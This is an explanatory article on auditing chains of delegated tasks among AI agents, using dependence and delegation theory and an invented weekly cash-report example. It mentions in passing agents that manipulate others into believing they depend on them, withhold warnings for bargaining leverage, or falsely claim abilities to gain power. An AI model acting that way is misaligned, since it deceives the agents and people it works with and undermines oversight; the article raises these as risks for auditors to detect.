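# Delegation and Dependence among AI Agents: How to Audit a Chain of Delegated Tasks

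## What a delegation chain is, and what an audit must find out

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of system that powers a chatbot. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, explains in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that an agent also has a memory and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. With an email tool, for example, an agent can send an email as well as draft it. Stein tracked 177,436 public tools and found that those that change things grew from 27% of all tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, with use estimated from downloads.

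Agents can also pass work to other agents. The agent that relies on another for a task is the delegator, and the agent it relies on is the delegatee. In this field, a task is an action paired with the result it should bring about, a definition that goes back to Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. A delegator may leave either part open. "Run this query on the accounts database" specifies the action. "Find out how much cash we hold" specifies only the result and leaves the method to the delegatee. An auditor has to check both parts, because a delegatee can reach the right result by a method nobody would have approved, or follow its instructions exactly without achieving what they were meant to achieve.

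### From one request to a graph of handovers

A delegation chain forms when an agent that has been given a task passes all or part of it to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the basic pattern, in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C.

In some systems a developer writes the handovers into the program, and an auditor can read them there. In others the language model decides on handovers during the run. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes this arrangement in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Codex CLI gives the model tools to start a subagent, send it input, wait for it, resume it or close it, and the model chooses when to use them and what task to assign. Because the chain forms only during the run, the auditor has to reconstruct it from the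 trace, the time-stamped record of messages, tool calls and outputs.

*Spine* (2026) describes a pattern in which each subagent works from its own context (the text available to the model) and can call subagents of its own before returning a result to its parent. Products set limits on this. Anthropic's Claude Code allows three layers of nesting and, by default, up to twenty subagents at once, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An ordinary subagent there starts without its parent's context, so the handbook says every handover should state the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the form of the answer, and when to stop and report uncertainty.

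How far a request branches depends on the task and the product. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared coding agents on long programming tasks and found that they generally created more subagents for harder tasks. Codex had an average peak of only between one and three subagents at a time, partly because its main agent did some of the programming itself.

Delegation among agents is best represented as a graph, and a delegation chain is one path through it. The graph would be a tree if every handover went to a new subagent and every result came straight back, but branches often meet, as when two agents read the same file or one agent picks up what another left behind. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) reports that, of 519 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) in which the coding agent CodeRabbit made automatic fixes, 81 followed work credited to other agents,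 such as Claude, Cursor or Codex. One agent's output had become another's input, though this does not establish that any agent had asked another for anything. An audit has to cover such links as well as explicit requests.

The use of single agents is easier to count than the handovers between them. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of one week's activity in June 2026 on GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. The sample covered 3.2 million users and 13.5 million sessions, and agents rather than users started 87% of the calls to a language model. Large coordinated groups of agents look much rarer. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports a Deloitte survey in which about 15% of 501 executives described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents at their companies, and another 42% were still testing a small number.

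### An invented case: the weekly cash report

Suppose a user in a finance department asks a planning agent, P, for a weekly cash report. P asks a data agent, D, for the figures and a writing agent, W, for the text. D may pass work to a backup data agent, B.

So far this is an ordinary branching chain. But the figures need exchange rates, and D's software reads these from a file. Another agent, R, refreshes that file for purposes of its own. If the file fails, the software falls back on a second rates agent, S. All this happens inside the software, and D knows of neither R nor S. Neither R nor S knows that D relies on it. (To say that an agent "knows" of another means only that its instructions, messages or stored notes contain that information.)

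| Link | How it arises | Which side knows of it |
|---|---|---|
| User and P | The user asks for the weekly cash report | Both |
| P and D | P asks for the figures | Both |
| P and W | P asks for the text | Both |
| D and B | D may pass work on | D, and B once work reaches it |
| D and R | D's software reads rates from a file that R refreshes | Neither |
| D and S | D's software turns to S if the file fails | Neither |

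An article published by O'Reilly describes a very similar arrangement at a bank, where a planning agent produces a daily liquidity summary and delegates the charts to one agent and a review of the text to another.

Asking every agent what it did and combining the answers may not show the auditor the whole chain. Falcone and Castelfranchi saw part of the difficulty in 1999. A delegator often hands over one piece of a plan without explaining the rest, and a delegatee often chooses a method that the delegator never sees, so agents can collaborate on a plan that none of them knows in full. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that at least one agent will know each part. That is true in the cash report but doesn't help much, because R can account for its file and D can account for its figures, but neither account includes the link between the two.

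### Dependence, delegation and commitment

Three different relations can hold between a pair of agents, and everyday language tends to run them together.

An agent depends on another when it cannot reach its goal alone and the other can supply what is missing, whether or not either knows it. In delegation, one agent relies on another. The delegator, in the words of Falcone and Castelfranchi, "needs or likes" an action of the other agent and includes it in its own plan. In a commitment, one agent (the debtor) is obliged to another (the creditor) to bring something about, and both recognise the obligation.

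The three relations often hold together. A shopkeeper who cannot do the shop's tax return hires an accountant, counts on having the return by April, and is owed it once the accountant agrees. But each can also hold without the others.

D depends on either R or S for exchange rates, but it has not delegated anything to them. D has never heard of them, so they cannot be part of its plan, and they have promised D nothing. If both stopped supplying rates tomorrow, the cash report would fail, but no agent would have broken a promise.

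Delegation without need is common enough that GitHub changed a product to reduce it. The main agent in Copilot CLI, the company's command-line assistant, sometimes started subagents for small jobs it could have done faster itself, and the subagents then repeated searches it had already done. GitHub made the agent more selective and tested the change on live traffic. Tool failures per session fell by 23% with no loss of quality, which is roughly what one would expect if many of the handovers had been unnecessary. A subagent that accepts such a job still owes its parent a result, but delegation can also occur with neither need nor obligation. For example, a coding agent that could run a project's tests itself might notice that another agent runs them every night, and plan its work around the results without asking the other agent for anything. Falcone and Castelfranchi call reliance without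 any request or agreement weak delegation, and point out that it may be one-sided.

Falcone and Castelfranchi would not quite accept this example, however. On their account a delegator always depends on the delegatee for something, even if only for saving time or effort, so the coding agent does depend on the nightly tests. The narrower sense of dependence works better for an audit, because the coding agent loses only a few minutes without the nightly tests, whereas D cannot produce its figures at all without R and S. An auditor who gives both links the same label will end up with a map on which nearly everything depends on nearly everything else, and the dangerous links are hard to find. Another reason to keep reliance and need apart is that Falcone and Castelfranchi require only that the delegator *believe* the delegatee able to do the task, and that belief can be false.

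A commitment can remain in force after the need and the plan that gave rise to it are gone. Suppose a translation agent has agreed to send a sales agent a French version of each weekly price list. The company then withdraws from its French-speaking markets, and the sales agent drops the French list from its plans, but nobody cancels the agreement. The translation agent still owes the list to the sales agent, its creditor, which no longer needs it or counts on it.

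Confusing these relations leads to mistaken findings. If the auditor of the cash report uses the log of requests to map dependence, the map will omit R and S. If the auditor finds R but treats D's need as R's obligation, the auditor will blame R for changing the layout of its own file, which R was free to do. An auditor who works only from agreements will spend time protecting the French price list.

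### The auditor's questions, in working order

The order matters, because most of these questions are hard to answer well until the earlier ones have answers.

1. Who needs whom? This comes before any reading of requests, since the most fragile links may never have involved one. In the cash report it is the question that should bring R and S to light.

2. What did each delegator hand over? The auditor needs to know whether the handover fixed an action, a result or both, and how much it left to the delegatee. A bare request for "the figures" leaves D to decide where to get them, and perhaps whether to involve B.

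3. What did each delegatee promise? P's message to D is evidence of a request. It takes something more, such as an acceptance or a standing rule that both sides recognise, to show that D owes P the figures.

4. Who authorised each step? D may be entitled to read the company's accounts without being entitled to let B read them. Ordinary logs are weak evidence on this point: as O'Reilly's article notes, they can show that one service called another, but not that anyone authorised the delegation.

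5. Which evidence should the auditor believe? Agents produce messages, plans and written reasoning about what they intend, and these stated intentions are easy to collect. D's would mention P and perhaps B, and would leave out R and S without containing a single false statement. The alternative is to work from capabilities, that is, from what each agent can actually achieve with the skills, resources and permissions it has. That approach can find the hidden links. It can also find too many, because it picks out every agent that could supply an exchange rate, including those that D's software never touches.

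6. Does the map survive a test? The auditor can take an agent away, run the task again and compare the results. If R goes and the report comes out unchanged, S may have stepped in, so one such run does not prove that R was irrelevant.

7. Who answers for the result? This has to wait until last, because a fair answer draws on everything before it: what an agent was able to do, what it had agreed to do, and what it had permission to do. Longer chains make it harder. Tomašev and colleagues observe that A may have an agreement with B, and B with C, while A has none with C and no way of monitoring it. B may even prefer that A not learn who C is.

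## Mapping who depends on whom, including dependence no agent knows about

The most fragile link in the cash report is D's need for exchange rates from R or S. An auditor can look for hidden links like this one because dependence is an objective fact about what agents want, can do and control, whether or not they know about it. In *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992) argued that objective dependence explains much of why people interact at all, and began to build a computational theory of it.

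Castelfranchi and colleagues also pointed out that existing dependences can produce new ones. For instance, if R and S use the same market data service, D needs that service too.

### From plans to missing parts

*On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) turns the idea into a procedure that a program can run. The procedure was meant for each agent to work out for itself which others it depends on, but an auditor can apply the same steps to every agent from outside.

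The procedure starts with four lists for each agent: its goals, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and its plans. A plan consists of a goal and the sequence of actions that leads to it. The auditor looks for any actions in a plan that the agent cannot perform.

The auditor next compares each goal with the plans for it. If the agent could carry out at least one plan alone, Sichman and Demazeau call it autonomous for that goal. If it has plans but each includes an action it cannot perform, it is dependent. An agent may also have a goal but no plan for it. For a dependent agent, the auditor then searches the other agents' lists for the missing action. Agent i depends on agent j if one of the plans contains an action that i cannot perform and j can.

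Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, works through an example with five researchers in a laboratory. Researcher 6, a telecommunications expert, has three goals. The first is to write a telecommunications paper, which researcher 6 can do alone. The second is to review a paper on signal processing. Only researcher 7 can analyse such a paper, so researcher 6 depends on researcher 7 for this goal. The third is to review a paper on software engineering, which nobody in the laboratory can analyse, so the procedure identifies no one on whom researcher 6 could depend.

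In the cash report, D's goal is to report the company's cash in a single currency. Its plan is to read the accounts, get today's exchange rates and convert. D can read and convert but has no rates of its own. R and S can both supply them, so the search finds both hidden links.

Sichman and Demazeau distinguish actions from resources, but then analyse only actions. For example, someone who needs a word translated can ask a bilingual colleague to translate it (an action) or borrow the colleague's dictionary (a resource). Hidden dependence among software agents often comes from files, access keys and shared quotas, so an auditor should add resources back before using the method. In *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, d'Inverno and Luck (1996) found a related gap in an earlier version of the model, which could not represent a resource that several agents share, such as an office printer.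 R's file is a shared resource of this kind.

### Whose plans the auditor uses

Two agents can look dependent or independent according to whose plans the auditor consults. Sichman and Demazeau account for this in their classification, which has six possible results. Once agent i has found that it cannot reach a goal alone, it uses its own plans to check whether it depends on agent j and whether j depends on it. If it finds that they depend on each other, it checks again using the plans it believes j has.

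| Dependence situation | What i's own plans show | What the plans i attributes to j show |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | i does not need j for this goal | No check |
| Unilateral dependence | i needs j, and j needs nothing from i | No check |
| Locally believed mutual dependence | Each needs the other for the same goal | No such two-way need |
| Mutually believed mutual dependence | Each needs the other for the same goal | The same two-way need |
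| Locally believed reciprocal dependence | Each needs the other, for different goals | No such two-way need |
| Mutually believed reciprocal dependence | Each needs the other, for different goals | The same two-way need |

In Sichman's laboratory, researchers 5 and 8 both want to write a paper on the foundations of multi-agent systems. Researcher 5 can write the content but cannot use the typesetting language LaTeX. Researcher 8 can use LaTeX but cannot write the content. Researcher 5's plan for the paper shows that they need each other, but researcher 8 has no plan for producing it. By the definitions in the table, this is a locally believed mutual dependence, and an auditor who looked only at researcher 8's plans would miss it.

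D has a similar problem. Its instructions may say only "report the balances in euros", a plan with no missing step, but the plan in its software includes reading R's file. The auditor should therefore take plans from code and configuration as well as from an agent's instructions, and note where each plan came from.

Sichman and Demazeau meant the six situations as a guide to choosing partners. They prefer a partner with the same goal, since it has no reason to take help and give nothing back. They also prefer a partner whose own plans already show the need, since it doesn't have to be persuaded. Unilateral dependence, which is D's position towards R, ranks last among the useful cases because the agent in need has nothing to offer.

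The auditor can also use the situations to check whether the agents' conclusions are consistent. If agent i concludes that both sets of plans show a mutual dependence and agent j does not, at least one of them has a false or incomplete picture of the other. The conclusions also conflict, less obviously, when both agents conclude that the dependence is "locally believed" and mutual. Agent i's conclusion implies that j's plans show no two-way need, while j's own conclusion implies that they do. The auditor can run this check without knowing which agent is right, but it doesn't work for D and R because neither has reached any conclusion about the other.

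### Possible help and real need

So far, an agent counts as a supplier if it could provide the missing part. d'Inverno and Luck objected that this shows only that the agent could help. In their view, one agent actually depends on another only if every plan for its goal requires the other's help. The objection is a good one, because many agents could supply an exchange rate, and an agent that needs one may not depend on any particular supplier.

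The result of their replacement formula can still change with how the auditor writes the plans, even when the agents stay the same. Under this formula, one agent depends on another if every plan contains an action that the other agent can perform and the first cannot. Suppose the auditor writes D's plan as "get a rate, then convert". Both R and S can get a rate, so D counts as dependent on each of them, although it could lose either one and still get a rate from the other. If the auditor instead writes two plans, "read R's file, then convert" and "ask S, then convert", D counts as dependent on neither.

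D depends on the pair. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), call this OR-dependence, meaning that any one of several agents would be enough. "Either-or dependence" is a plainer name. In their AND-dependence, or joint dependence, the agent needs all of the others, as when a coding agent cannot release a change until one agent has approved it and another has deployed it. Losing one agent may be harmless in an either-or dependence but stops the task in a joint one. Plain arrows look the same in both cases, so the map should label each dependence as either-or or joint.

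Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish two kinds of two-way dependence. In mutual dependence, two agents need each other for the same goal, so each has a stake in the other's success. In reciprocal dependence, which is the basis of exchange, they need each other for different goals, and neither has a stake in what the other wants.

Mutual dependence can also go unnoticed. Suppose D needs R's rates, and R decides which currencies to refresh by reading a list that D's software happens to produce. If a bug drops the Swiss franc from the list, R stops refreshing the franc, and D's next report uses an old rate. Each agent's records, read separately, show it doing its job.

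### Putting numbers on "cannot"

Agents built on language models rarely succeed always or never. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this with a degree of ability, the probability that an agent will succeed at a task in a given context and at a given time. Above an upper threshold, which they write as σ (sigma), the agent has the power to do the task. Below a lower threshold, ζ (zeta), it lacks that power. Between the two, the matter is uncertain. Objective dependence then joins one agent's lack of power to another's power:

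ObjDep(i, j, task, context, time) = LoPow(i, task, context, time) **and** Pow(j, task, context, time)

Here LoPow means "lacks the power" and Pow means "has the power". The formal version has a small flaw because Falcone and Castelfranchi define lacking a power as not having it, which leaves out the uncertain band that their thresholds create. An auditor can fix this by allowing "unclear" as an answer alongside "yes" and "no".

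To apply the formula to the cash report, suppose the auditor sets the thresholds at 0.2 and 0.9 and measures the following (invented) success rates.

| Agent | What it is trying to do | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Convert currencies correctly without outside rates | 8% | Lacks the power |
| R | Supply correct rates | Over 90% | Has the power |
| S | Supply correct rates | Over 90% | Has the power |
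| P | Write the report's text itself | 92% | Has the power |

The formula requires the same task on both sides, but R does not convert anything, so the auditor has to narrow the task to the missing part, which is having the right rate for the day. If D's arithmetic never fails, its 8% is the share of days on which the last rate it stored is still correct, so the figure also applies to the narrower task. D lacks the power to do this task and R and S each have it, so D depends on R or S. The calculation does not use D's beliefs.

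P, by contrast, can write the text itself. It prefers to use W but does not depend on it, however good W is.

That last finding is less secure than it looks, because 92% is close to the upper threshold. If it came from 46 successes in 50 trials, P's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. If the auditor raised the upper threshold to 0.95, P would fall into the uncertain band with no change in its behaviour. A map should state its thresholds and the number of trials behind each figure.

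The formula also considers agents two at a time, which can mislead when several are involved. In a joint dependence on two suppliers that each succeed 92% of the time, each supplier passes the 0.9 threshold, but if their failures are independent, both succeed together only about 85% of the time. In an either-or dependence on two suppliers that each succeed 70% of the time, neither passes the threshold, so the formula finds no dependence on either. Yet if failures are again independent, an agent that notices every failure and turns to the other supplier would succeed 91% of the time. The auditor therefore needs figures for groups as well as for pairs.

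Independence is a large assumption here. If R and S each fail in slightly under 10% of cases for unrelated reasons, both fail in less than 1% of cases. If they fail together because they draw on the same market data service, both could fail in close to 10% of cases, and S would add little protection as a fallback.

These figures hold only for a particular context and period. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that a dependence network changes whenever goals, skills or resources change, or when an agent joins or leaves, so the map needs a date.

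### What a strict threshold costs

A high upper threshold shrinks the list of agents that count as able to help, though it sounds cautious. Simulations by Falcone and Sapienza in *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies* (2023) show the drawbacks this can have.

Each run had six agents, three "human" and three "artificial", and 32 blocks of various shapes, colours and weights. Humans could move only cylinders and cones, and artificial agents only cubes and spheres, so they had reason to trade help. Every agent started with five blocks and had the same goal, to stack two blue blocks and place two light ones on the table. The best possible score was 6. Agents posted their needs on a shared board and made a deal when each could do something for the other. (Falcone and Sapienza call any such two-way need "mutual", a looser use of the word than the one above.)

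Each agent accepted only partners whose estimated chance of success exceeded its own threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The estimate was (past successes + 1) / (past attempts + 2), so a partner with no record got 0.5. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Experiment | Threshold | Score | Tasks completed | Share of tasks delegated | Success rate of delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free use of partners, most trusted first | 0.25 | 1.39 | 13.31 | 32% | 53% |
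| | 0.5 | 1.35 | 13.0 | 18% | 68% |
| | 0.75 | 1.27 | 12.64 | 6% | 76% |
| 2. One use only, random choice among accepted partners | 0.25 | 1.21 | 12.2 | 13% | 52% |
| | 0.5 | 1.22 | 12.38 | 9% | 65% |
| | 0.75 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 4% | 68% |
| 3. As in 2, with three agents of ability 0.4 and three of 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 8.45 | 22% | 63% |
| | 0.75 | 1.57 | 8.8 | 7% | 78% |

In the first experiment, the least selective agents did best. Their partners failed almost half the time, but these agents delegated about five times as often as the most selective ones and lost only time when an attempt failed. When each agent could rely on a partner only once, agents with the strict threshold did slightly better. The gaps in the second and third experiments were only 0.04 and 0.02 points.

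A wrong cash figure can do more harm than a missing one, so a finance department has more reason to use a strict threshold than these agents did. Where a failed attempt does little harm and is easy to notice, the same threshold would remove useful suppliers from the map. The simulations provide little evidence about hidden dependence, because the agents observed their world almost perfectly and announced their needs on the board.

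### Who knows about the dependence

The auditor can use objective dependence to find where a failure could start, but also needs to know what the agents believe to predict how they will respond. Falcone and Castelfranchi define believed dependence (their term is "subjective dependence") by adding a belief to each half of the earlier formula. Agent i believes that it depends on j when i believes that it lacks the power to do the task and that j has it.

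An agent can misjudge its own abilities or another agent's. It misses a real dependence if it overrates itself or underrates the supplier. D would overrate itself, for example, if it had a note that its stored rates were always current. An agent imagines a dependence if it underrates itself or credits another agent with an ability that agent lacks. Underrating itself may lead it to hand over work it could have done. Two agents can also agree and both be mistaken.

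Beliefs about dependence can change while the facts stay the same, and some agents may benefit from changing those beliefs. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways for an agent to make another depend on it, or think it does. The first agent can deprive the other of a skill or resource, give it a new goal that it cannot reach alone, or persuade it that competing suppliers are less capable. An auditor who finds the message "the rates service is down, send conversions to me" should check whether the service was down.

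Where the dependence is real, there are four possibilities for who knows of it, and each tends to fail in its own way.

| Who knows | Example | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | P cannot get the figures itself and has asked D for them | They understand the need differently: P wants closing balances and D sends midday ones |
| Only the agent in need | An invoicing agent copies tax rates from a page that another agent maintains | The supplier moves the page or stops updating it, and warns nobody |
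| Only the supplier | An agent sees from access records that a sales agent's software reads its price list, which the sales agent's instructions never mention | The sales agent has no fallback and looks for the fault in the wrong place, while the supplier holds an advantage over it |
| Neither | D's software reads the file that R refreshes | R changes the file for good reasons, D's figures go wrong, and neither agent's records connect the two events |

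The invoicing agent's reliance is also weak delegation. In the price-list case, only the supplier can give a warning, so it could do the most to prevent a failure. But Falcone and Castelfranchi's account suggests that the supplier might withhold the warning, because an agent that knows others need it can use that knowledge in bargaining.

In the last case, the severity of the failure depends on whether D's software can detect it. If R's file disappears, the software detects the loss and switches to S. If R adds a column and the software starts reading yesterday's rates, no error occurs, so the software never switches. The auditor should ask whether a fallback exists and what would trigger it.

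Falcone and Sapienza remark that only an observer who controls the simulated world from outside can know the objective dependences. Nobody has that view of a working company, so the auditor's map is an estimate pieced together from code, permissions and access records. One way to check it is to remove an agent and see what breaks.

### How objective is objective dependence?

Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory is less independent of the agents' point of view than the word "objective" suggests. One difficulty is whether convenience counts. Their formula requires the agent in need to lack the power to do the task, while their verbal explanation also covers resources that the agent has but finds "less convenient to use". In the example of the nightly tests, P does not depend on W under the formula, but does under the explanation if W is quicker.

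The narrower sense of dependence, the one in the formula, is again the better guide for an audit. d'Inverno and Luck observed that an agent may involve others in a task it could do alone, out of laziness, for efficiency or to spread responsibility. These links still belong on the map, perhaps as dotted lines, because a preference can become a need. If P always uses W and an engineer deletes P's unused writing instructions, P now needs W.

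A deeper problem is that supposedly objective dependence can itself depend on what an agent believes. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that an agent must believe it has a power before it can decide to use it, so an agent unaware of a power does not really have it. Suppose that D's tools include a connection to a rates service, but D's instructions never mention it and D has never used it. On Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, D cannot fetch its own rates and really does depend on R or S, although an engineer would say that D can fetch them itself. Adding a sentence about the connection to D's instructions would end that dependence without giving D any new tool.

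They are not entirely consistent about this, because they also say that an agent can mistakenly think it lacks a power which "objectively and potentially" it has. If power strictly required awareness, no agent could make that mistake.

The central idea still holds, because the theory only requires agents to know their own powers. R has to know how to refresh its file, but R and D don't have to know about each other, so the dependence can still go unnoticed by both. An auditor can test D twice, once as configured and once after pointing out the unused tool. If D succeeds only the second time, the map should show that it depends on R or S today, with a note that this is easy to fix.

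Sichman and Demazeau also assume that agents never deliberately give false information and that each has complete and correct knowledge of itself. They therefore treat an agent's own statements as the best source of information about it, followed by inference, then direct observation, then what other agents say. They recognise that the first assumption might not hold, and suggest studying agents that falsely claim abilities to gain power over others. But even an honest account from D would leave out R and S. Whether the auditor should fill the four lists from tests of ability or from agents' own statements is therefore an open question at this stage.

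### What preferences add

A supplier may be able to help but have no reason to. Grossi and Turrini account for this in *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games* by using game theory to define dependence in terms of preferences. A game specifies each player's available strategies and how each player ranks the possible outcomes. Player i depends on player j for an outcome if j's choice in that outcome is the best one for i, given what everyone else is doing. In a stricter version, j's choice must be best for i whatever the others do.

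They apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table lists the payoff for one player, Row, first and the payoff for the other, Column, second.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Who depends on whom |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | Row on Column, and Column on Row |
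| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0, 3 | Column on Row and on itself |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 3, 0 | Row on Column and on itself |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | Each on itself only |

When both players cooperate, Row gets 2. Row would have got 0 if Column had defected, so Column's choice is the best one for Row, and Row's choice is likewise the best one for Column. When both defect, each would have done better if the other had cooperated. Each choice then serves only the player who makes it, which is what "depends on itself" means here.

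Cooperation is therefore a loop of favours, and it is unstable because each player would gain by withdrawing its own favour. Grossi and Turrini prove that when every player belongs to such a loop (a player that serves itself counts as a loop of one), some exchange of strategies between players makes the outcome stable. They illustrate this with two horsemen racing for a prize that goes to the owner of the slower horse. Both ride so slowly that the race stalls. When a passer-by tells them to swap horses, each has a reason to ride fast. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row made Column's choice and Column made Row's, both would choose cooperation.

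For the cash report, D depends on R's preferences as well as its abilities. While R prefers its file's current layout, D can read the file without asking R for a favour. If R came to prefer a layout that D's software cannot read, D would need R to act against that preference and would have nothing to offer in return. A map drawn only from abilities would not show this risk, because R's abilities would not have changed.

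However, this definition counts too many agents as dependent to be useful for drawing the whole map. If i doesn't care what j does, every choice j could make is trivially among the best for i, so i counts as dependent on j. The auditor can exclude such cases by requiring that at least one of j's alternatives would leave i worse off. The definition would also count P as dependent on W whenever P leaves the text to W and W does it well. It also requires a ranking of outcomes for every agent, which an auditor would usually have to guess from behaviour. Preferences are more useful for annotating links the auditor has already found.

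### Where the map can stop

R has suppliers, which have suppliers of their own, so without a stopping rule the map of a weekly cash report could grow to cover much of the financial system. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, Liao and Meyer, 2021) offers a test for when a group of agents can be studied separately. In the paper's systems, each agent follows a local rule that specifies which agents to consult in a given situation and how to act on their answers. A group is an "independent component" if its members take input only from one another. The group may still send information out, so an audit of the cash report does not need to follow everyone who reads it.

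A group of agents that meets the first condition, taking no outside input, can still depend on outsiders. Luo and colleagues describe two agents that take no input from each other, but must both follow their rules for a result to come about. They therefore add a second condition, that the group's members bring about the result by following their rules, whatever outsiders do. The auditor looks for the smallest group that meets both conditions, since otherwise the auditor could always choose the whole system.

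The main example has two trains approaching a single-track tunnel from opposite ends. Each queries the other about the urgency of its journey, and the more urgent train goes first. The trains meet both conditions together, though neither train meets either condition alone.

In the cash report, D's software reads R's file, so P, D, W and B are not a closed group, though they appear to be one from the messages alone. An auditor should count files, databases and shared memory as input. Adding R and S closes the group as far as the known agents go. If the market data behind the rates comes from an ordinary commercial service, the auditor can record its accuracy as an assumption and stop there. If another agent compiles the data, that agent belongs in the group.

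The second condition may widen the boundary further. Suppose a clean-up agent has permission to delete old files, including R's. The group takes no input from the clean-up agent, but it cannot guarantee the report while that agent can delete the rates. The auditor can include the clean-up agent within the boundary or recommend withdrawing its permission.

Checking every possible group soon becomes impractical, since each extra agent doubles the number of combinations. Luo and colleagues reduce the work by drawing an arrow from each agent to those that use its output, then sorting the agents into layers, with those that need no input at the bottom. Each agent, together with everything beneath it, is then a candidate group to check. In an example with five agents, this leaves only a handful of the 32 combinations. The method has to treat agents that feed each other in a circle as a single point.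 Every ordinary delegation forms such a circle, because the request goes one way and the result comes back, so an auditor who wants to see any layers should draw only the flow of results. R and S then sit at the bottom, with D above them and P above D.

One good run is not enough to determine the boundary. Luo and colleagues prove that a group which takes no outside input across a set of possible runs also takes none in any smaller set drawn from it. The reverse does not hold. In a week when R's file works, the group of P, D, W, B and R takes nothing from S, so the trace gives no reason to include S. The reason is in the code, which calls S when the file fails. The auditor should therefore draw the boundary from the code and configuration as well as from the trace.

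## Classifying how each task was handed over

The map shows which agents need each other, but not whether any of them handed over a task. Whether a task was handed over affects what the auditor can recommend. If R had agreed to supply D with exchange rates, the auditor could hold R to the agreement. R made no such agreement, so someone has to arrange one first or give D another source of rates.

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify handovers by what the agents believe, want and have agreed. On their theory, one agent can delegate to another without any outward interaction. This makes delegation harder to audit than objective dependence, because an auditor can test what D is able to do but has to look for evidence of what D believed. For agents built on language models, that evidence is in their instructions, plans, messages and stored notes.

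### Relying on an agent without asking it

Suppose agent A relies on agent B for a task. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation when six conditions hold:

- A wants the task done.
- A believes that B has the power to do it.
- A believes that B will do it in time and, if B is the kind of agent that has intentions, that B intends to.
- A prefers to get the task done through B.
- A has made it a goal to get the task done through B.
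- A has decided not to do the task itself.

All six conditions describe A. Castelfranchi writes in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* that B "can be unaware" that anyone is counting on it. The coding agent that plans its work around another agent's nightly tests meets all six. An auditor can check for the last condition in the coding agent's plan, which will have a step that uses the test results but no step that runs the tests.

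D's link to R does not qualify as delegation, because D has no beliefs about R. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, say that to delegate to B, A must hold several beliefs, including that it needs B or is at least better off relying on it. If A has not noticed its dependence, there is no delegation of any kind.

R's records look the same whether or not D is counting on R, because R is unaware of D in both cases. Only evidence from D's side can distinguish weak delegation from unnoticed dependence. The auditor should also find out who wrote D's software, because an engineer who set D to read the file, knowing that R refreshes it, was relying on R and may remember what they expected R to do.

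When weak delegation fails, it helps to find out which of the delegator's beliefs was wrong. Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate A's trust in B by multiplying three estimates, each between 0 and 1: that circumstances will allow B to do the task, that B is able to do it, and that B will actually do it. If the test server is down every other night, the coding agent might put these estimates at 0.5, 1 and 1. If the server is reliable but the testing agent does half its runs incorrectly, they might be 1, 0.5 and 1. Trust is 0.5 in both cases, but repairing the server would help only in the first. Multiplying the estimates assumes they are independent, which is doubtful because an agent may be more likely to abandon a task it does badly.

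### From influence to agreement

An agent can also get another to act without asking it. *Delegation and mental states*, a set of slides by Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues (2006), lists "mild delegation" between the weak and strict forms but does not define it. The closest definition is of "active delegation", in a paper with the same title by Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007). In active delegation, A wants B to bring about a result and believes that B will not do so unless A intervenes. A also does not believe that the result is already in place or that it will come about whatever B does. In passive delegation, which corresponds to the weak form, A thinks that B may act without any intervention.

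The slides illustrate the difference with a woman who expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom and another who forces her flatmate to do it. Active delegation also includes requests, since they too are a way of getting someone to act. For an audit, it makes sense to use "mild" more narrowly, only for influence without agreement.

Troquard and colleagues show that, under the definition of active delegation, A cannot delegate a task to B if A believes that a third agent will get it done anyway. This would exclude a case where P asks B to calculate the cash figures as a check on D, while expecting D's figures to arrive. An auditor should still record that as delegation, and can avoid the conflict with the definition by describing B's task as producing a second, independent set of figures.

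Strict delegation requires an explicit agreement. Falcone and Castelfranchi start from four conditions: A wants the task done, A believes B can do it, A prefers to get it done through B, and B believes it can do it. Once the two agree, these four and six others become mutual beliefs, meaning that both agents hold them, each believes the other holds them, and so on. The six include that B will finish in time, that B intends to do the task for A, and that B is socially committed to A, meaning it owes A the task.

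No trace can show an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, so an auditor can reasonably rely on a request, an acceptance that restates the task, and no later sign that either side understood the task differently. A bare "OK" is weaker evidence, because B could have sent it after misreading the request.

D's link to R could take any of these forms without a change to the file. If an engineer notes in D's instructions that R refreshes the rates every morning, and D starts scheduling its work for the afternoon, D has weakly delegated the refreshing to R. If D adds the Swiss franc to a list that R reads, so that R will start fetching that rate, the delegation is mild. If D asks R to refresh the file by seven each morning and R agrees, the delegation is strict.

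### Does delegation require a message?

Longin and Nguyen argue in *Delegation as a communicative act* that an agent delegates by communicating, much as people promise or give orders. They would classify the coding agent's use of the nightly tests as reliance, which they treat as one part of delegation.

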